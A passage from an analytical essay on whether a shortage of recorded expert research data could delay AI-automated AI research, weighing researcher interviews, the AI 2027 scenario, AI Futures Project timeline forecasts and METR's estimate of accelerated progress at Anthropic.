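Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. On this view, recording more researchers would mostly add mediocre ideas. Two others thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, which a model might learn from the results of past experiments.

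Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers know what internal records and results exist, so their confidence is some evidence that data isn't a severe problem at those companies. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them.

Data was even less prominent a year earlier. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, spoke to eight researchers and listed five obstacles: reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long inputs, deep reasoning and novelty. Missing data could cause some of these. One participant's example of novelty was getting methods to work at extremely large scale when they had never worked on small models. Few people have done this, and even fewer have recorded it.

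All eight expected automating engineering to be enough to speed up AI research substantially. One said that an AI able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate work that takes up 60% of their time. If that work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the researcher would work $1/(1-0.6)$, or 2.5, times as fast. A shortage of data on research taste wouldn't prevent this speed-up, but it could prevent a larger one.

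Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a reply to *AI 2027*, argues that improving data will be hard to automate. Its example comes from Tülu 3, an openly documented set of models. A small dataset meant to teach the model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics, which nobody had planned. The article considers this a lucky find and doubts that an AI trying to raise test scores would make many such discoveries.

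One commenter, who considers rapid acceleration likely, replied that *AI 2027* already allows for this difficulty. Its larger speed-ups come only from AIs that beat people at all of AI research, including messy work with data. The scenario assumes that people working without AI would need about five years to get from a superhuman coder to an AI of that kind.

In *AI 2027*, superhuman coders make research five times as fast, which would shorten those five years to one. But suppose the work includes two years of recording people, which can run alongside everything else but can't go any faster. The work would then take two years, so the recording would delay it by one year. The commenter thought a threefold speed-up more likely. The work would then take 20 months without the recording, and the delay would be only four months.

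### Forecasts that leave data out

The most detailed public forecasts don't include data as a separate input. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict when a company will have a superhuman AI researcher, meaning that it would rather rely on its AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They work for the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*.

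| What the method extrapolates | Expected arrival |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| How much employees say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| How much of its research Anthropic says it has automated | Late 2027 |
| How much extra speed-up each gain in AI capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only runs that match the current speed-up | February 2027 |

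The August version, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), based its forecasts of automated coding on time horizons, the speed-up that engineers get from AI, and AI companies' revenue. The model uses these to estimate how much "effective compute" an automated coder needs. Effective compute counts better software as extra computing power. For example, a method that halves the computing power needed to train a given AI system doubles the effective compute. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) traces the idea to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra.

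The model therefore counts better data as part of software progress. Forethought thinks that a large part of the measured improvement in software may have come from better data. If so, extending the past trend assumes that companies will keep improving their data as easily as before. That may become harder once they have paid for most of what experts can readily demonstrate, in which case the forecast dates would be too early.

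Other models have the same gap. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes progress in algorithms as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

where $A$ is the current level of the algorithms, $E$ is the computing power spent on research, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are positive constants. A higher $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Neither data nor researchers' labour appears in the equation.

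The milestones in *AI 2027* may deliberately exclude data collection. One of the scenario's forecasters, quoted in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, said the milestones covered whatever researchers and engineers now do inside AI companies to improve AI's research ability. The forecaster was inclined to leave out other activities, and the main one that came to mind was data collection. An AI could therefore count as a superhuman researcher even if its next improvement had to wait for people to record new data.

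The strongest evidence behind the November forecast suggests that a lack of data hasn't slowed AI progress so far. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Their combined score on a set of tests used to rise by about 15 points a year and now rises by about 29. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

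METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. That implies an AI-driven speed-up of $1 + 0.8 \times 0.9$, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. If a lack of expert records seriously limited progress in general, growth in the scores should have slowed.

However, most of those tests have a clear goal and a checkable result, so they measure the skills that a company can train without expert records. Their scores could keep rising quickly even if AI barely improved at choosing research problems. Lifland and colleagues' first method assumes that research taste improves along with everything else. TasteVal supports this for choosing experiments, but the evidence for choosing problems is much weaker.

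The forecasts have also moved by more than most estimates of how long scarce data could cause a delay. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Lifland's August median for the same milestone was January 2030. Three months later, Lifland thought a superhuman AI researcher, which is a higher bar, would probably arrive in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other people who changed their forecasts after METR's report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

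If a superhuman AI researcher would otherwise be ready at the end of 2027, a company has little time for new recordings. Suppose it starts recording six-month projects in January 2027 and needs three months to train its final model. The recordings would be ready by July, so they would cause no delay. If the company finds after two months of testing that it recorded the wrong things, a second round would run from September to February 2028, and the final model would be ready at the end of May, five months late. If everything else takes until mid-2028, as the forecast based on employees' reports suggests, even the second round would cause no delay.

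For a leading company, a delay of several months seems more likely than one of several years, because it already has its researchers' code, messages and corrections to AI agents. People can also keep making the decisions that have hardly any examples. A delay of years would be plausible if skills learned by trial and error carried over so badly that nearly every part of research needed its own data. The same few experts would then have to demonstrate one skill after another, so the company couldn't save time by recording everything at once.
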